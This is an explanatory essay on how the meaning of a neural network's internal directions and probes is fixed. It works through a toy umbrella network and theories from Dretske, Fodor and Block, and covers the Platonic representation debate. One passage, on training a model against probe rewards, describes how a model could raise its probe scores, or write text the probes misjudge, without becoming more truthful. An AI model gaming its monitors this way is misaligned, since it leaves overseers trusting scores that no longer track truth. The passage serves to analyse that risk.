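# What fixes the meaning of a neural network's internal representation, and whether further training changes it

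## What is a hidden direction, and what would it be for one to mean something?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Engineers choose the architecture and the training data, but training settles the details, and nobody specifies what any particular number in the middle layers stands for. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks, have found patterns in these numbers that vary with things people have words for, such as the sentiment of a film review, the latitude of a city, or the truth of a statement. They label the patterns accordingly and have begun to act on the labels, for instance by raising an alarm when a pattern appears or by training a model to produce more of it. The question of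 what would make such a label correct belongs partly to machine learning and partly to the philosophy of mind, where people have argued for decades about what makes a brain state a thought about dogs rather than horses.

### Activations, directions and readouts

Each layer of a network consists of units, or neurons. When an input arrives, every unit takes on a number, its activation, and the activations of one layer together form a list, the activation vector. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, picture this list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. A hidden direction is a line in that space ("hidden" because the layer lies between input and output), and its value on an input is how far the activation vector extends along the line. In symbols,

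r = h · d

where h is the activation vector, d is a list of the same length that picks out the direction, and the dot means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. If h is (2, 1) and d is (0.6, 0.8), then r is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Both units contribute, so neither of them alone gives the value.

The idea that networks store concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) credit a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with making the phrase popular, and count 447 new papers that used it in 2025. Word vectors were an early example. The step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", suggesting a direction for gender. The survey also lists exceptions. Some language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and a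 search in two models found no linear representation of relations that come up rarely in text, such as the one between a company and its chief executive. A direction is therefore one of several ways a network may store a concept, and the question of meaning applies to circles as well as directions.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states that, where the hypothesis holds, the direction's value should rise as the property becomes more present in the input. Beckmann and Queloz caution against always reading that value as an amount. It may be one for redness or loudness, but an entity such as the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't come in degrees, so they suggest reading the value there as the strength of the evidence that the text is about the bridge.

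Researchers often look for a direction by fitting a readout, or probe, which is a small function outside the network that turns activations into a score for a concept. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a common procedure. It runs sentences labeled 1 or 0 through a language model, records the activations at each sentence's last token (a word or piece of a word), and fits a logistic classifier to them. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and uses a squashing function to turn the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights are a list just like d, so fitting a linear readout amounts to choosing a direction and a threshold on it above which the answer is yes.

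Attaching a readout to a network doesn't change how the network runs. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that a successful linear readout shows that a later stage could use the information, but not that any later stage does. A readout's accuracy also depends on which concept the researchers choose. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small language model trained on records of games of Othello, a board game with black and white stones. Linear readouts for "black or white" were only 62 to 75% accurate, while readouts for "my stone or your stone" from the same model reached 99% in the fourth of its seven layers.

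### The head, the loss and the update

A network also has parts that read its own activations. The final step in a language model is a prediction head, which Lee and colleagues write out as a formula. Every word in the vocabulary has a vector. The head takes the dot product of each word's vector with the final activation vector, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The head therefore does the same arithmetic as a linear readout, with one direction for each word, but it also determines the network's output. Philosophers call a downstream part that uses a representation a "consumer", and the head is the clearest example in a language model. The middle layers are consumers too, since each uses the activations of earlier layers. However, the theorems about linear structure that Lee and colleagues review cover only the last layer, and the evidence for the middle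 layers is experimental.

Training changes a network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects later units. The network computes new activations for every input, but its weights stay the same until training changes them. A loss is a formula that scores how badly the network did; for a language model, it is usually large when the network gave a low probability to the word that came next. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if only that weight changed slightly. A gradient update shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this step many times.

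A training update changes the network's weights, not r itself. After the update, the same text produces a different activation vector, and later layers may use that vector differently. The loss can also be based on the network's internal values instead of its output. For example, a developer can include the value of a direction or the score of a readout in the loss to train the network to make that number larger or smaller.

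### Vehicle, content and error

People in machine learning call nearly all of this "representation". *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) argues that the field applies the word so freely that it no longer picks out a useful kind of thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) finds the engineers' usage helpful for describing and comparing what goes on inside models. But it points out that philosophers also require an internal state that tracks something to stand for something, and a theory to explain why it stands for that thing.

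A representation has a vehicle, which does the representing, and a content, which is what the vehicle represents. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, describes the vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and is responsible for producing behaviour. On a paper map, the lines of ink are the vehicle and the layout of the streets is the content. In a network, the vehicle might be a direction, and the content might be that it is raining.

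Interpretability researchers have mostly used one word, "feature", for both something inside a network and the property of the input that it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay, finds both uses in a 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues. That paper treats features as parts of the network when it says they "are connected by weights", but as properties of the dog when it describes neurons for "recognizing dog related features". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that this confusion hides two separate lines of research, one into which contents a model represents and one into which parts of the model carry them. Even when "feature" refers to something inside the network, its meaning varies, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear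 directions and circuit components among the possibilities.

A state's content determines when the state is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of the belief that today is sunny. Whether that belief is true depends on both the weather and what the belief is about. On a bright, chilly morning it is true, but the belief that today is hot would be false. According to the same entry, many philosophers think a state must be able to misrepresent in order to represent at all. A state that counted as correct whatever the weather would not distinguish sunny days from others, so it could hardly be about sunshine.

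Natural signs lack this capacity. Smoke is a sign of fire, but when it comes from a machine on a theatre stage, any mistake belongs to the person who infers a fire, not to the smoke. Fred Dretske, whose work the encyclopedia surveys, put the contrast in terms of indication. A state can indicate rain only if it is raining, but it can represent rain on a dry day. This requires the state's content to stay fixed, because if the content shifted to fit whatever caused the state on each occasion, the state could never be wrong.

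A vehicle misrepresents a situation when it keeps its content and that content is false of the situation. This differs from a change of content and from having no content at all. For any theory of representation, the encyclopedia therefore separates the question of what makes a state representational from the question of what gives it one particular content instead of another.

### A network that predicts umbrellas

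A small example helps to keep these possibilities apart. The network in it is an invention, as are its numbers.

The network reads short texts, each about a single day, and it rains on half of the days. Each text may contain either or both of two cues. Cue A, such as a mention of dark clouds, is present on 90% of rainy days and absent on 90% of dry days. Cue B, such as a mention of people hurrying, is present on 60% of rainy days and absent on 60% of dry days. The cues are independent given the weather, so once we know whether it rained, knowing whether one cue is present doesn't help predict the other. On rainy days the text continues with the word "umbrella", and on dry days with some other word.

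The network's middle layer has one unit for each of the two cues, set to 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent. The direction of interest is d = (1, 0), so its value is r = A. The head predicts "umbrella" when r = 1 and does not use cue B. A researcher has fitted a readout that outputs "rain" when r is at least 0.5. In 1,000 texts, we would expect the following.

| Cue A | Cue B | Rainy days | Dry days | r | Readout |
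|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 270 | 20 | 1 | rain |
| present | absent | 180 | 30 | 1 | rain |
| absent | present | 30 | 180 | 0 | no rain |
| absent | absent | 20 | 270 | 0 | no rain |

The head and the readout are both right on 900 texts. Cue B would not improve any yes-or-no answer, because the answer indicated by cue A is already the more likely one in every row.

For the 50 texts about dry days that mention dark clouds, r is 1 and the readout is "rain". If the content of r = 1 is that it is raining, then r misrepresents the weather 50 times. If the content is that the text mentions dark clouds, r is correct every time and the researcher's label is wrong. If r has no content, like the smoke on the stage, then nothing in the network is true or false. All three descriptions fit every number in the table. Checking the readout against more weather reports would give a more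 precise error rate, but it wouldn't show which description is right.

### Four candidates for what fixes the content

Something beyond the score has to decide, and philosophers and interpretability researchers have proposed four main candidates.

On the correlation account, r means rain because it goes with rain, so knowing r reduces one's uncertainty about the weather, by an amount called mutual information. On the causal-role account, r means whatever makes sense of how the rest of the network uses it, which here is to predict an umbrella. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) quotes Daniel Dennett's claim that content must be "a function of its function in the system". On the training-history account, r means whatever it tracked that led training to keep it, much as the heart's function, on one common view in biology, is the effect for which natural selection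 kept hearts. On the purpose account, r means what it contributes to the job people use the network for, in the way that a computer's trackpad has the function of moving the cursor because its designers and users want it to do that.

Each account gives some reason to say that r means "rain" in the umbrella network, though some give better reasons than others. The accounts lead to different answers when something changes, for example when the weights make r respond to different texts, the head stops using r, or people put the network to a new use. Further training can cause the first two changes at once.

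Developers now train models on readouts. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) set out to make Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model from Google, assert fewer falsehoods (hallucinations). They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade claims and corrections in Gemma's text, and fitted probes to Gemma's activations to predict those grades. During training, whenever a probe flagged a claim as doubtful, the model had to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retraction or correction, and that score went into the model's reward. The probes cost about a ninetieth as much per scored answer as the original grading did. With the probes monitoring its output and picking the best of 32 attempts at each retraction or correction, the trained model produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original, although only about 10 of those percentage points came from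 making fewer false claims to begin with.

During training, the reward probes ran on the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma rather than on the student's own. If they had run on the student's activations, training could have raised the score by changing how the student encodes a false sentence, without making the sentence any less false. With a frozen copy, the student can affect its score only through the text it writes. It might still learn to write text that the probes score wrongly, but training doesn't change how the frozen copy encodes that text.

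At test time, however, Prasad and colleagues also run the same probes on the trained student, reasoning that the student and the original started from the same weights. This assumes that the directions still indicate what they indicated before training. The assumption may be reasonable after modest training on a reward that doesn't come from the activations the readout scores, but it is riskier when the training signal comes from those activations. A developer who trained the umbrella network to score high on its rain readout, and saw the scores rise, would need to know whether r = 1 still indicated rain, indicated something else, or no longer indicated anything.

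## Does a direction mean whatever it correlates with?

The correlation account is the simplest of the four. Philosophers came to it after giving up on an older idea, that a thought represents whatever it resembles. If a thought resembles a dog, the dog also resembles the thought, but the dog doesn't represent the thought. Resemblance also can't determine which of two similar things is represented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* takes an example from a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she played the right part in causing it.

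Fred Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* started from information instead of causes, and philosophers call the resulting family of views informational semantics. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and on this approach a brain state's content is built from the same kind of link. Jerry Fodor instead described the link in terms of laws connecting properties, such as a law that dogs cause a certain brain state.

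Baker and colleagues describe a broad usage of "represents" in which any internal state represents whatever it statistically depends on, unless the dependence is a fluke. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. In a narrower usage, a layer represents something to the extent that a linear readout can recover it from the layer's activations, so the format of the information also matters. For example, the signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but a linear readout can't extract the object's identity until later stages of the brain have processed them.

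### Counting the bits

Claude Shannon's theory of communication, from 1948, supplies the measure. The entropy of a variable, H(X), is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits. For a yes-or-no question where one answer has probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 when the answer is certain. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about X that comes from learning Y:

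I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known.

In the umbrella network, it rains on half of the days, so H(rain) is 1 bit. When r = 1, it is raining in 450 of 500 texts, which leaves an uncertainty of H(0.1) = 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 ≈ 0.47 bits. The uncertainty is the same when r = 0, because it is dry in 450 of 500 texts. So I(rain; r) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

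A readout's accuracy gives a lower bound on this number. If a readout gets an evenly split yes-or-no question right 90% of the time, the activations must carry at least 0.53 bits about the answer, though they may carry more that the readout can't use. Later layers can make information about the weather easier to extract, but they can't add any that the text lacked.

The trouble is that r carries information about many things. The same calculation for some rival contents gives the following.

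| What r = 1 might mean | Mutual information with r (bits) |
|---|---|
| The text mentions dark clouds | 1.00 |
| It is raining, or the text mentions dark clouds | 0.76 |
| It is raining | 0.53 |
| The next word is "umbrella" | 0.53 |
| The text mentions people hurrying | 0.02 |

If r represents everything it carries information about, it represents all five, including the hurrying people, which the network doesn't use to compute r. The hurrying people correlate with r only because both depend on the weather. If r represents only what it carries the most information about, it represents the mention of dark clouds, and the label "rain" is wrong.

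Dretske's indication is stricter than mutual information, since it allows no exceptions under the relevant background conditions. By this standard, r = 1 indicates a mention of dark clouds but not rain. Neither indication nor mutual information is enough for representation. Wu (2026) points out in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that a system can have high mutual information with something in its environment without using any of its states to stand for that thing. Philosophers have therefore disagreed about what representation requires beyond correlation.

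### Dogs, foxes and dark clouds

Fodor named the main difficulty the disjunction problem in 1984. Suppose dogs cause a certain brain state, and so do foxes seen from far away in bad light. We want to say that the state means "dog" and that the person who sees the fox has made a mistake. But the state correlates better with dogs-or-foxes than with dogs. If a state means whatever it correlates with best, this one means "dog or fox", and the person was right. The second row of the table shows the same problem for the umbrella network. "It is raining, or the text mentions dark clouds" scores about 0.23 bits higher than "it is raining", and it is true every time r = 1.

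Besides foxes, the state's unwanted causes might include a drug, an electrode, or the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" The person who hears the question thinks of a dog but hasn't mistaken anything for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* therefore warn against treating the disjunction problem and the problem of false belief as the same thing. Many such cases arise in language models, because a text can ask whether it will rain, or deny that it will, and a direction for rain might respond to it without error.

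A separate difficulty is deciding which link in the causal chain a state represents. A dog reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image causes a brain state. The dog and the image are both causes of that state, so a causal theorist has to explain why it means the dog rather than the image. For r, the chain runs from the rain to a writer who notices the clouds, then to the words on the page and the network's cue unit. Each step can lose information about the weather but cannot add any. Therefore r always carries at least as much information about a nearer link as about a more distant one, and any rule that picks the candidate r carries the most information about will favour something close to the input. The wider dispute over whether language models represent words or the world starts from this fact.

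One solution, a version of which Stampe proposed, is to let only the causes that operate in normal conditions fix a state's meaning. A tree usually grows one ring a year, so twelve rings mean twelve years, even though a tree may fail to add a ring in a terrible year. Similarly, people don't confuse foxes with dogs in good light, so the state that dogs cause would mean "dog" and not "dog or fox". But retinal images of dogs are present in good light too, so this doesn't settle whether the state means dogs or those images. Fodor also asked why the state should keep its good-light meaning in bad light, when one could just as well say that it means "dog" in good light and "dog or fox" in bad. For the umbrella network, normal texts would presumably be those in which clouds go with rain, but it's hard to see a reason to choose those texts other than that r is supposed to mean rain.

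Dretske appealed to learning instead. During a training period, a teacher makes sure that the state responds only to dogs, and if a fox sets it off afterwards, that is an error. Fodor objected that nobody can say when learning ends. This objection is weaker for networks, because their developers stop updating the weights on a definite date, although they may start again. His other objection is harder to answer. If the student had met the fox during training, it would have set off the state then too. So the student seems to have learned "dog or fox" all along, unless we appeal to what the teacher intended, which explains the state's meaning by somebody else's thoughts. *Naturalizing Semantics*, an essay on Fodor and Dretske, also concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to make misrepresentation possible. The problem is worse for the umbrella network, because r = 1 on dry days with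 dark clouds throughout its training. Many philosophers have since turned to functions, which depend on why a state was kept as well as on what sets it off.

Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory, from 1999, uses a different statistic. A mental term refers to the natural kind (such as a species or a chemical substance) whose members are most efficient at causing it. If four of the six members of one kind that a person meets trigger the term, and all three members of another kind do, the term refers to the second kind, even though the first triggered it more often. The "dog" state therefore doesn't refer to foxes, since most of the foxes a person meets don't trigger it. But a retinal image of a dog is at least as efficient as the dog, and only the restriction to natural kinds rules it out. The umbrella network needs the restriction too, because rain sets r to 1 in 90% of cases and a mention of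 dark clouds does so in 100%. The restriction makes the theory less useful for interpretability, because many of the labels that researchers care about, such as "this claim is false", don't name natural kinds.

### Fodor's reply

Fodor's own solution, which he developed from 1987 onwards, ranks the causes instead of filtering them. Foxes cause the "dog" state only because dogs do, since a person whom dogs didn't affect in this way would have no "dog" state for a fox to set off by mistake. The reverse doesn't hold. Dogs would still cause the state in someone who never mistook a fox for one. He called this asymmetric dependence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, a state means "dog" if

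1. it is a law that dogs cause the state;
2. anything else that causes the state does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at a single time and is not a matter of history.

The last condition rules out cases like Pavlov's dogs. The bell made them salivate only because food had done so earlier, but salivating isn't a thought about food.

In the umbrella network, Fodor's conditions give r the content "the text mentions dark clouds", not "rain". For r to mean "rain", the link from dry days with dark clouds to r = 1 would have to depend on the link from rain to r = 1. If writers stopped mentioning dark clouds on rainy days, rain would no longer affect r, but a text that mentioned dark clouds on a dry day would still set r to 1, so the first link does not depend on the second. If someone instead cut the connection from the cue to r, neither rain nor dry-day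 clouds would affect r. Both links therefore depend on the link from the cue to r, which depends on neither of them.

Fodor discussed this difficulty using the example of dogs and visual images of dogs, and gave two reasons for thinking that his theory escaped it. Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, dispute both. The theory would also have trouble with a more realistic network in which r combined many cues, such as clouds, puddles and wet coats. Breaking the link from any one cue would leave the link from rain to r intact, and changing how rain shows up in texts would leave the link from every cue intact. No link would be the one on which all the others depend, so on his theory r would have no content.

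In one sense, the network's response to clouds does depend on rain. If clouds had never gone with rain in the training texts, they would not have helped to predict "umbrella", and nothing in training would have led the network to give them weight. But this is a dependence on the past, which Fodor's third condition rules out. Using it would mean giving up that condition and appealing to the network's training history.

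Direct stimulation is a further problem. Adams and Aizawa pointed out in 1994 that an electrode could presumably set off almost any brain state, whether or not dogs could, and this would violate the second condition for nearly every state. The example was mostly hypothetical for brains, but interpretability researchers routinely set activations by hand, and they can produce r = 1 that way as easily as by typing "dark clouds". A defender could say that only causes arriving through the input count. That may be reasonable, but it needs a justification that doesn't already assume what the state means. Critics have the same worry about the theory as a whole. The theory says that a fox's power to set off a pattern of neurons depends on a dog's. The obvious explanation is that the pattern means "dog" and we mistake foxes for dogs, but this relies on the meaning that the dependence was supposed to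 explain.

Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, also argue that Fodor's conditions do not do what he claimed. Some people still seek a solution, but none has won general agreement. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan wrote that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out contents as fine-grained as those we take mental representations to have.

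### Symmetry and error

Mutual information is symmetric, so computing it as H(r) − H(r|rain) again gives 1 − 0.47. If carrying information were enough for representing, rain would represent r just as r represents rain, so the account would share the fault of the resemblance theory it replaced. Requiring a representation to be an effect of what it represents fixes this, but the green leaves that Baker and colleagues mention would still represent past sunlight.

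A deeper problem is that correlation doesn't distinguish correct representation from error. Baker and colleagues compare a person with normal sight to one wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The person wearing the glasses reaches left for objects on the right, and we want to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet the statistical dependence between the scene and the internal state is equally strong in both people. Similarly, suppose we rewire the umbrella network so that r = 1 when the text doesn't mention dark clouds, and leave the head unchanged. The network now predicts "umbrella" on the wrong days and is right on 100 texts out of 1,000, but r still carries exactly 0.53 bits of information about rain.

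The amount of information also depends on the texts. Suppose we run the original network on texts about a desert where it never rains. If r means "rain", then every r = 1 is a false alarm. But the weather there is certain, so H(rain) is 0, and r carries no information about it. On the correlation account, r therefore doesn't represent rain on these texts, so it can't misrepresent it either. A defender can reply that we should measure the correlation on the texts the network learned from. I(rain; r) is then 0.53 bits again, but the defender has to explain why those texts are the ones that count.

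Angela Mendelovici has argued that a theory of content must also allow for states that are always wrong in the same way. Someone might think that objects have intrinsic heaviness, a property that nothing has, and wrongly infer that a rock would be just as hard to lift on the moon. That mistake makes sense only if the person's state is about intrinsic heaviness, yet nothing intrinsically heavy has ever caused that state or correlated with it.

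*Interpretational Semantics*, a book chapter on computational theories of the mind, raises another objection. These theories use representations to explain how a system tracks the world, so the explanation is circular if representing the world just is tracking it. The objection is right about r itself, since "r correlates with rain because it represents rain" would explain nothing. It has less force against explanations of the output, because r's correlation with rain and the head's use of r do help explain why the network outputs "umbrella" on rainy days. But that explanation needs only the correlation and the wiring, and calling r a representation adds nothing to it.

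### Do similar activations show a shared content?

A recent dispute in machine learning concerns correlations between two networks, rather than between a network and the world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from images and another from text. They gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then compared which items each model represented as similar. They found closer matches between more capable models.

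Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some of this agreement could arise by chance. Many similarity scores, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the pairwise similarities within one model's activations with those within another's. Even for unrelated activations, the expected score is above zero and grows roughly as d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of items, so wider models look more alike. Depth has a similar effect because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. The best score tends to be higher when there are more pairs to compare, even in noise.

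The control is to shuffle which caption goes with which picture, using the same shuffle for all the layers of one model, and then recompute the best score over all layer pairs. Repeating this many times shows what scores chance produces. The threshold is the score that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. Scores below the threshold become 0, and the rest are rescaled so that a perfect match stays at 1. With a threshold of 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.15/0.75, or 0.20. On pairs of artificial models made of random numbers, the best raw score rose as the models went from 2 layers to 128, but the rescaled score didn't.

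Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison on 1,024 picture–caption pairs and 204 pairs of vision and language models. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another measure of overall shape, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The trend in these global measures was much weaker, but it did not disappear. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a local measure, which counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models share. Two models would share only about 1% of these neighbours by chance, whatever their width. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to which, but not on the distances between them, and say that this "refines rather than refutes" the original hypothesis.

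Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute this correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer, they point out, and is highest where the activations spread over the most dimensions. When a score is the best match across all layer pairs, its threshold tends to follow the pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that actually matched best. If the threshold grows faster than the scores as models get larger, calibration can turn a rising trend into a falling one. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it changed a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared layers fixed in advance, either halfway through the models or at the end, the trend kept its sign after calibration. They regard global convergence as an open question. They also note that the convergence Huh and colleagues claimed amounts to agreement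 on all distances, a much stronger condition than the shared neighbours used as evidence for it.

Landau and Keren argue that even if models do come to arrange things in the same way, as the Platonic side predicts, this couldn't show what the models represent. Similarity scores measure whether two systems organise their inputs alike, and they inherit the disjunction problem. Two copies of the umbrella network have identical activations, so they get a perfect score on any similarity measure, but we can't learn from that score whether r means rain or a mention of dark clouds. The copies agree even on the 50 dry days when r = 1. Landau and Keren aim this argument at the strong reading of the hypothesis, that models are recovering the structure of reality itself. The weaker reading, that models learn similar statistical structure from their data, doesn't depend on a theory of content.

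Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues as showing that larger models offer more chance correlations between activations and the properties researchers are looking for. However, Gröger and colleagues compared activations only with other activations, not with properties of the world such as the weather. The worry still applies to readouts, since a linear readout with more weights than training examples can usually fit even random labels, but checking for this requires a separate control with shuffled labels.

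A low similarity score doesn't show a difference in content either. If we multiply the umbrella network's first unit by 3 and divide the head's weight on that unit by 3, every prediction stays the same, but the distances between texts in the middle layer change, and in some cases so does the order of those distances. Shi and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a linear autoencoder, a simple network that learns to reproduce its input. Under an idealised form of training, two runs from different random starting weights can reach solutions with the same outputs, but the CKA between their activations is almost surely below 1. Adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, removes this difference between runs on the same data.

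One could compare models with the world instead of with each other. *The Platonic Universe*, by Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, proposes doing this in astronomy, because astronomers already describe galaxies by physical parameters that convergence can be measured against. This is a better test of whether models track reality. But a direction that correlates with a galaxy's mass will also correlate with its brightness and with any image features that indicate mass, so the correlation doesn't show which of these the direction represents.

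### What the account gets right

Baker and colleagues observe that if an internal state carries no information about something, there is little point in calling it a representation of that thing. Carrying some information is therefore a minimum requirement for representation. If the umbrella network had a third unit that took the value 0 or 1 at random, its mutual information with the weather would be 0, and nothing about the network's training or purpose would make it plausible that this unit signaled rain to the head. The unit for cue B carries about 0.03 bits, so it barely meets the requirement.

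The requirement needs some limits, because people can think about unicorns and imagine scenes that never happen, and these thoughts have no actual unicorn or scene to correlate with. Causal theorists usually answer that their conditions are sufficient for content but not necessary, or that we build such thoughts out of parts, like "horse" and "horn", that do correlate with something. The desert texts also show that the information need only be present in some suitable set of situations, since a state can represent rain in a place where it never rains. With those limits, a failed readout is some evidence against a label, provided that researchers tried readouts flexible enough to find the information in whatever form it takes. A successful readout makes the label a candidate, which researchers can test by changing the activations and watching the output.

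## Does a direction mean what the network does with it?

A thermostat's metal strip bends as the room warms, so its shape carries information about the temperature, but few people would say that the thermostat understands warmth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* uses this comparison to present an argument, which it traces to Wilfrid Sellars, Gilbert Harman and Robert Brandom, that having the concept of red takes more than responding to red things. A person who has the concept also knows that whatever is red is coloured and isn't blue, and can use this in reasoning. The strip can switch the heating on, but it takes no part in such reasoning.

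Correlation also can't distinguish two ways of thinking about the same thing. Table salt is sodium chloride, so any state that carries information about one carries the same information about the other. Yet someone who knows both terms may believe that table salt dissolves but doubt that sodium chloride does. Conceptual role semantics counts this as a difference in meaning because the two thoughts lead the person to different conclusions.

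Block's *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (1997) describes conceptual role semantics as the view that a representation's meaning is its role in the agent's cognitive life, such as in perception, thought and decision-making. He traces it to Wittgenstein and Sellars, and in contemporary philosophy to Harman and Hartry Field. The role includes what a state would do as well as what it does. Suppose a dog kept quiet, but I would have run if it had growled. That is part of the role of my thought about the dog.

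Only some of a thought's effects count towards its meaning. Happy thoughts may strengthen a person's immune system, but that effect isn't part of their content. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, compares this with the culinary role of herring. Herring affect whatever they eat and whatever eats them, but their culinary role includes only what bears on human dining. A state's conceptual role likewise includes only the causes and effects that mediate inference, decision-making and the like.

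### The word "and"

The theory works best for "and". Someone who accepts P and accepts Q is ready to accept "P and Q", and someone who accepts "P and Q" is ready to accept each part. Chalmers's *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* describes an inferential approach on which a mental symbol with this role picks out conjunction. The symbol has no object to correlate with, and describing these inferences seems to capture its whole meaning.

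Even here, not every set of rules gives a word a meaning. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior made up a connective, "tonk", with two rules, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. From P one may infer "P tonk Q", and from "P tonk Q" one may infer Q. Together these rules let one infer any sentence from "grass is green", including "grass is not green". Prior took this to show that rules of inference can't create a meaning. The traditional reply, from Nuel Belnap, is that new rules give a word a meaning only if they don't let us draw new conclusions that can be stated in the old vocabulary, and the rules for "tonk" do.

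A network can compute "and" with a single unit that takes the value 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. That is correct only if 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false". If 1 stands for "false" and 0 for "true" in both the inputs and the output, the same unit gives "false" only when both inputs are false, which is the rule for "or". The philosophers' version avoids this problem because it starts from a person who accepts sentences, and accepting a sentence means taking it as true, whereas a unit's value of 1 doesn't by itself mean "true".

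### Twin Earth and the second factor

In 1975 Hilary Putnam described a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different compound that seems identical to water. Each of us has a double there. The double's word "water" leads to the same inferences and actions as ours, but it refers to XYZ rather than H₂O. If Putnam is right, two people's thoughts can play all the same roles inside their heads and still be about different things.

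Block accepts this and adds a second factor to the theory. Suppose that a man on Earth and his double both notice that their trousers are on fire, and both jump into a swimming pool. Their thoughts concern different liquids, but the same thing in both heads explains why they jump. Block identifies it with conceptual role. The second factor is reference, the relation between what is in the head and things outside it, which he leaves to a causal theory or some other account. Thoughts can also share a reference but differ in conceptual role, since "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" refer to the same man but have different roles. Dretske had objected that processing symbols without connecting them to the world is like turning the crank of an ice-cream maker with no cream in it. Block replied that the second factor supplies this connection.

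Harman explains meaning with a single factor, functional role. In a passage reprinted in *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, he says that functional role involves relations to things in the world, "including things in the past and future". On his account, the concept of red is what it is partly because of its role in perceiving red objects. Block calls such roles long-arm, as opposed to the short-arm roles in his own theory, which stop at the skin.

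Block objects to the long-arm version with the example of an astronaut from Earth who lands in a lake of XYZ and radios home that he is surrounded by water. Putnam would say the message is false. But on the long-arm version it would be true, because at that moment the astronaut's perceptions and actions connect his word with XYZ. To avoid this, Harman appeals to the normal context, so that the word's role involves the substance the astronaut normally uses it for. Block thinks that with enough additions of this kind, the outer part of a long-arm role becomes a theory of reference. If so, the difference between the two versions is merely verbal.

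In a 1992 book, Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked what holds Block's two factors, role and truth conditions, together, and why a sentence couldn't have the role of "water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block answers that conceptual role semantics doesn't restrict which roles go with which truth conditions, and that anyone who believes in both faces the same question. This is fair, but the question matters more to someone who says that meaning consists of the two together. Suppose a thinker's sentence has the role of "water is greenish" but is true on all the wrong occasions. Either the thinker is making mistakes or we have paired the role with the wrong truth conditions, and we can't tell which from the theory.

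Block had given a partial answer in 1986, arguing that an expression's role determines what kind of link to the world fixes its reference, but not what the expression is linked to. His example is Saul Kripke's story in which Moses did none of the things the Bible says he did and was really an Egyptian fig merchant who made up tales about himself. People who consider this story tend to say that Moses didn't do those things, not that he never existed. Their use of the name therefore shows that it refers to whoever stands in the right causal relation to it, not to whoever fits the description. This answer relies on thinkers who can consider imaginary cases, and the umbrella network can't consider a story about clouds without rain, so we have no such judgments to show what kind of link fixes the reference of r.

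### The role of a direction

A network has a clearer boundary than a person does, since a text goes in at one end and a predicted word comes out at the other. The input role of r is how the text determines its value, and its output role is how that value affects later layers and the prediction. In the umbrella network, a mention of dark clouds sets r to 1, and r = 1 makes the head predict "umbrella". The counterfactual role of r is what would happen if r took a value that the text doesn't give it. Researchers test this by intervention, which means setting the value by hand and running the rest of the network.

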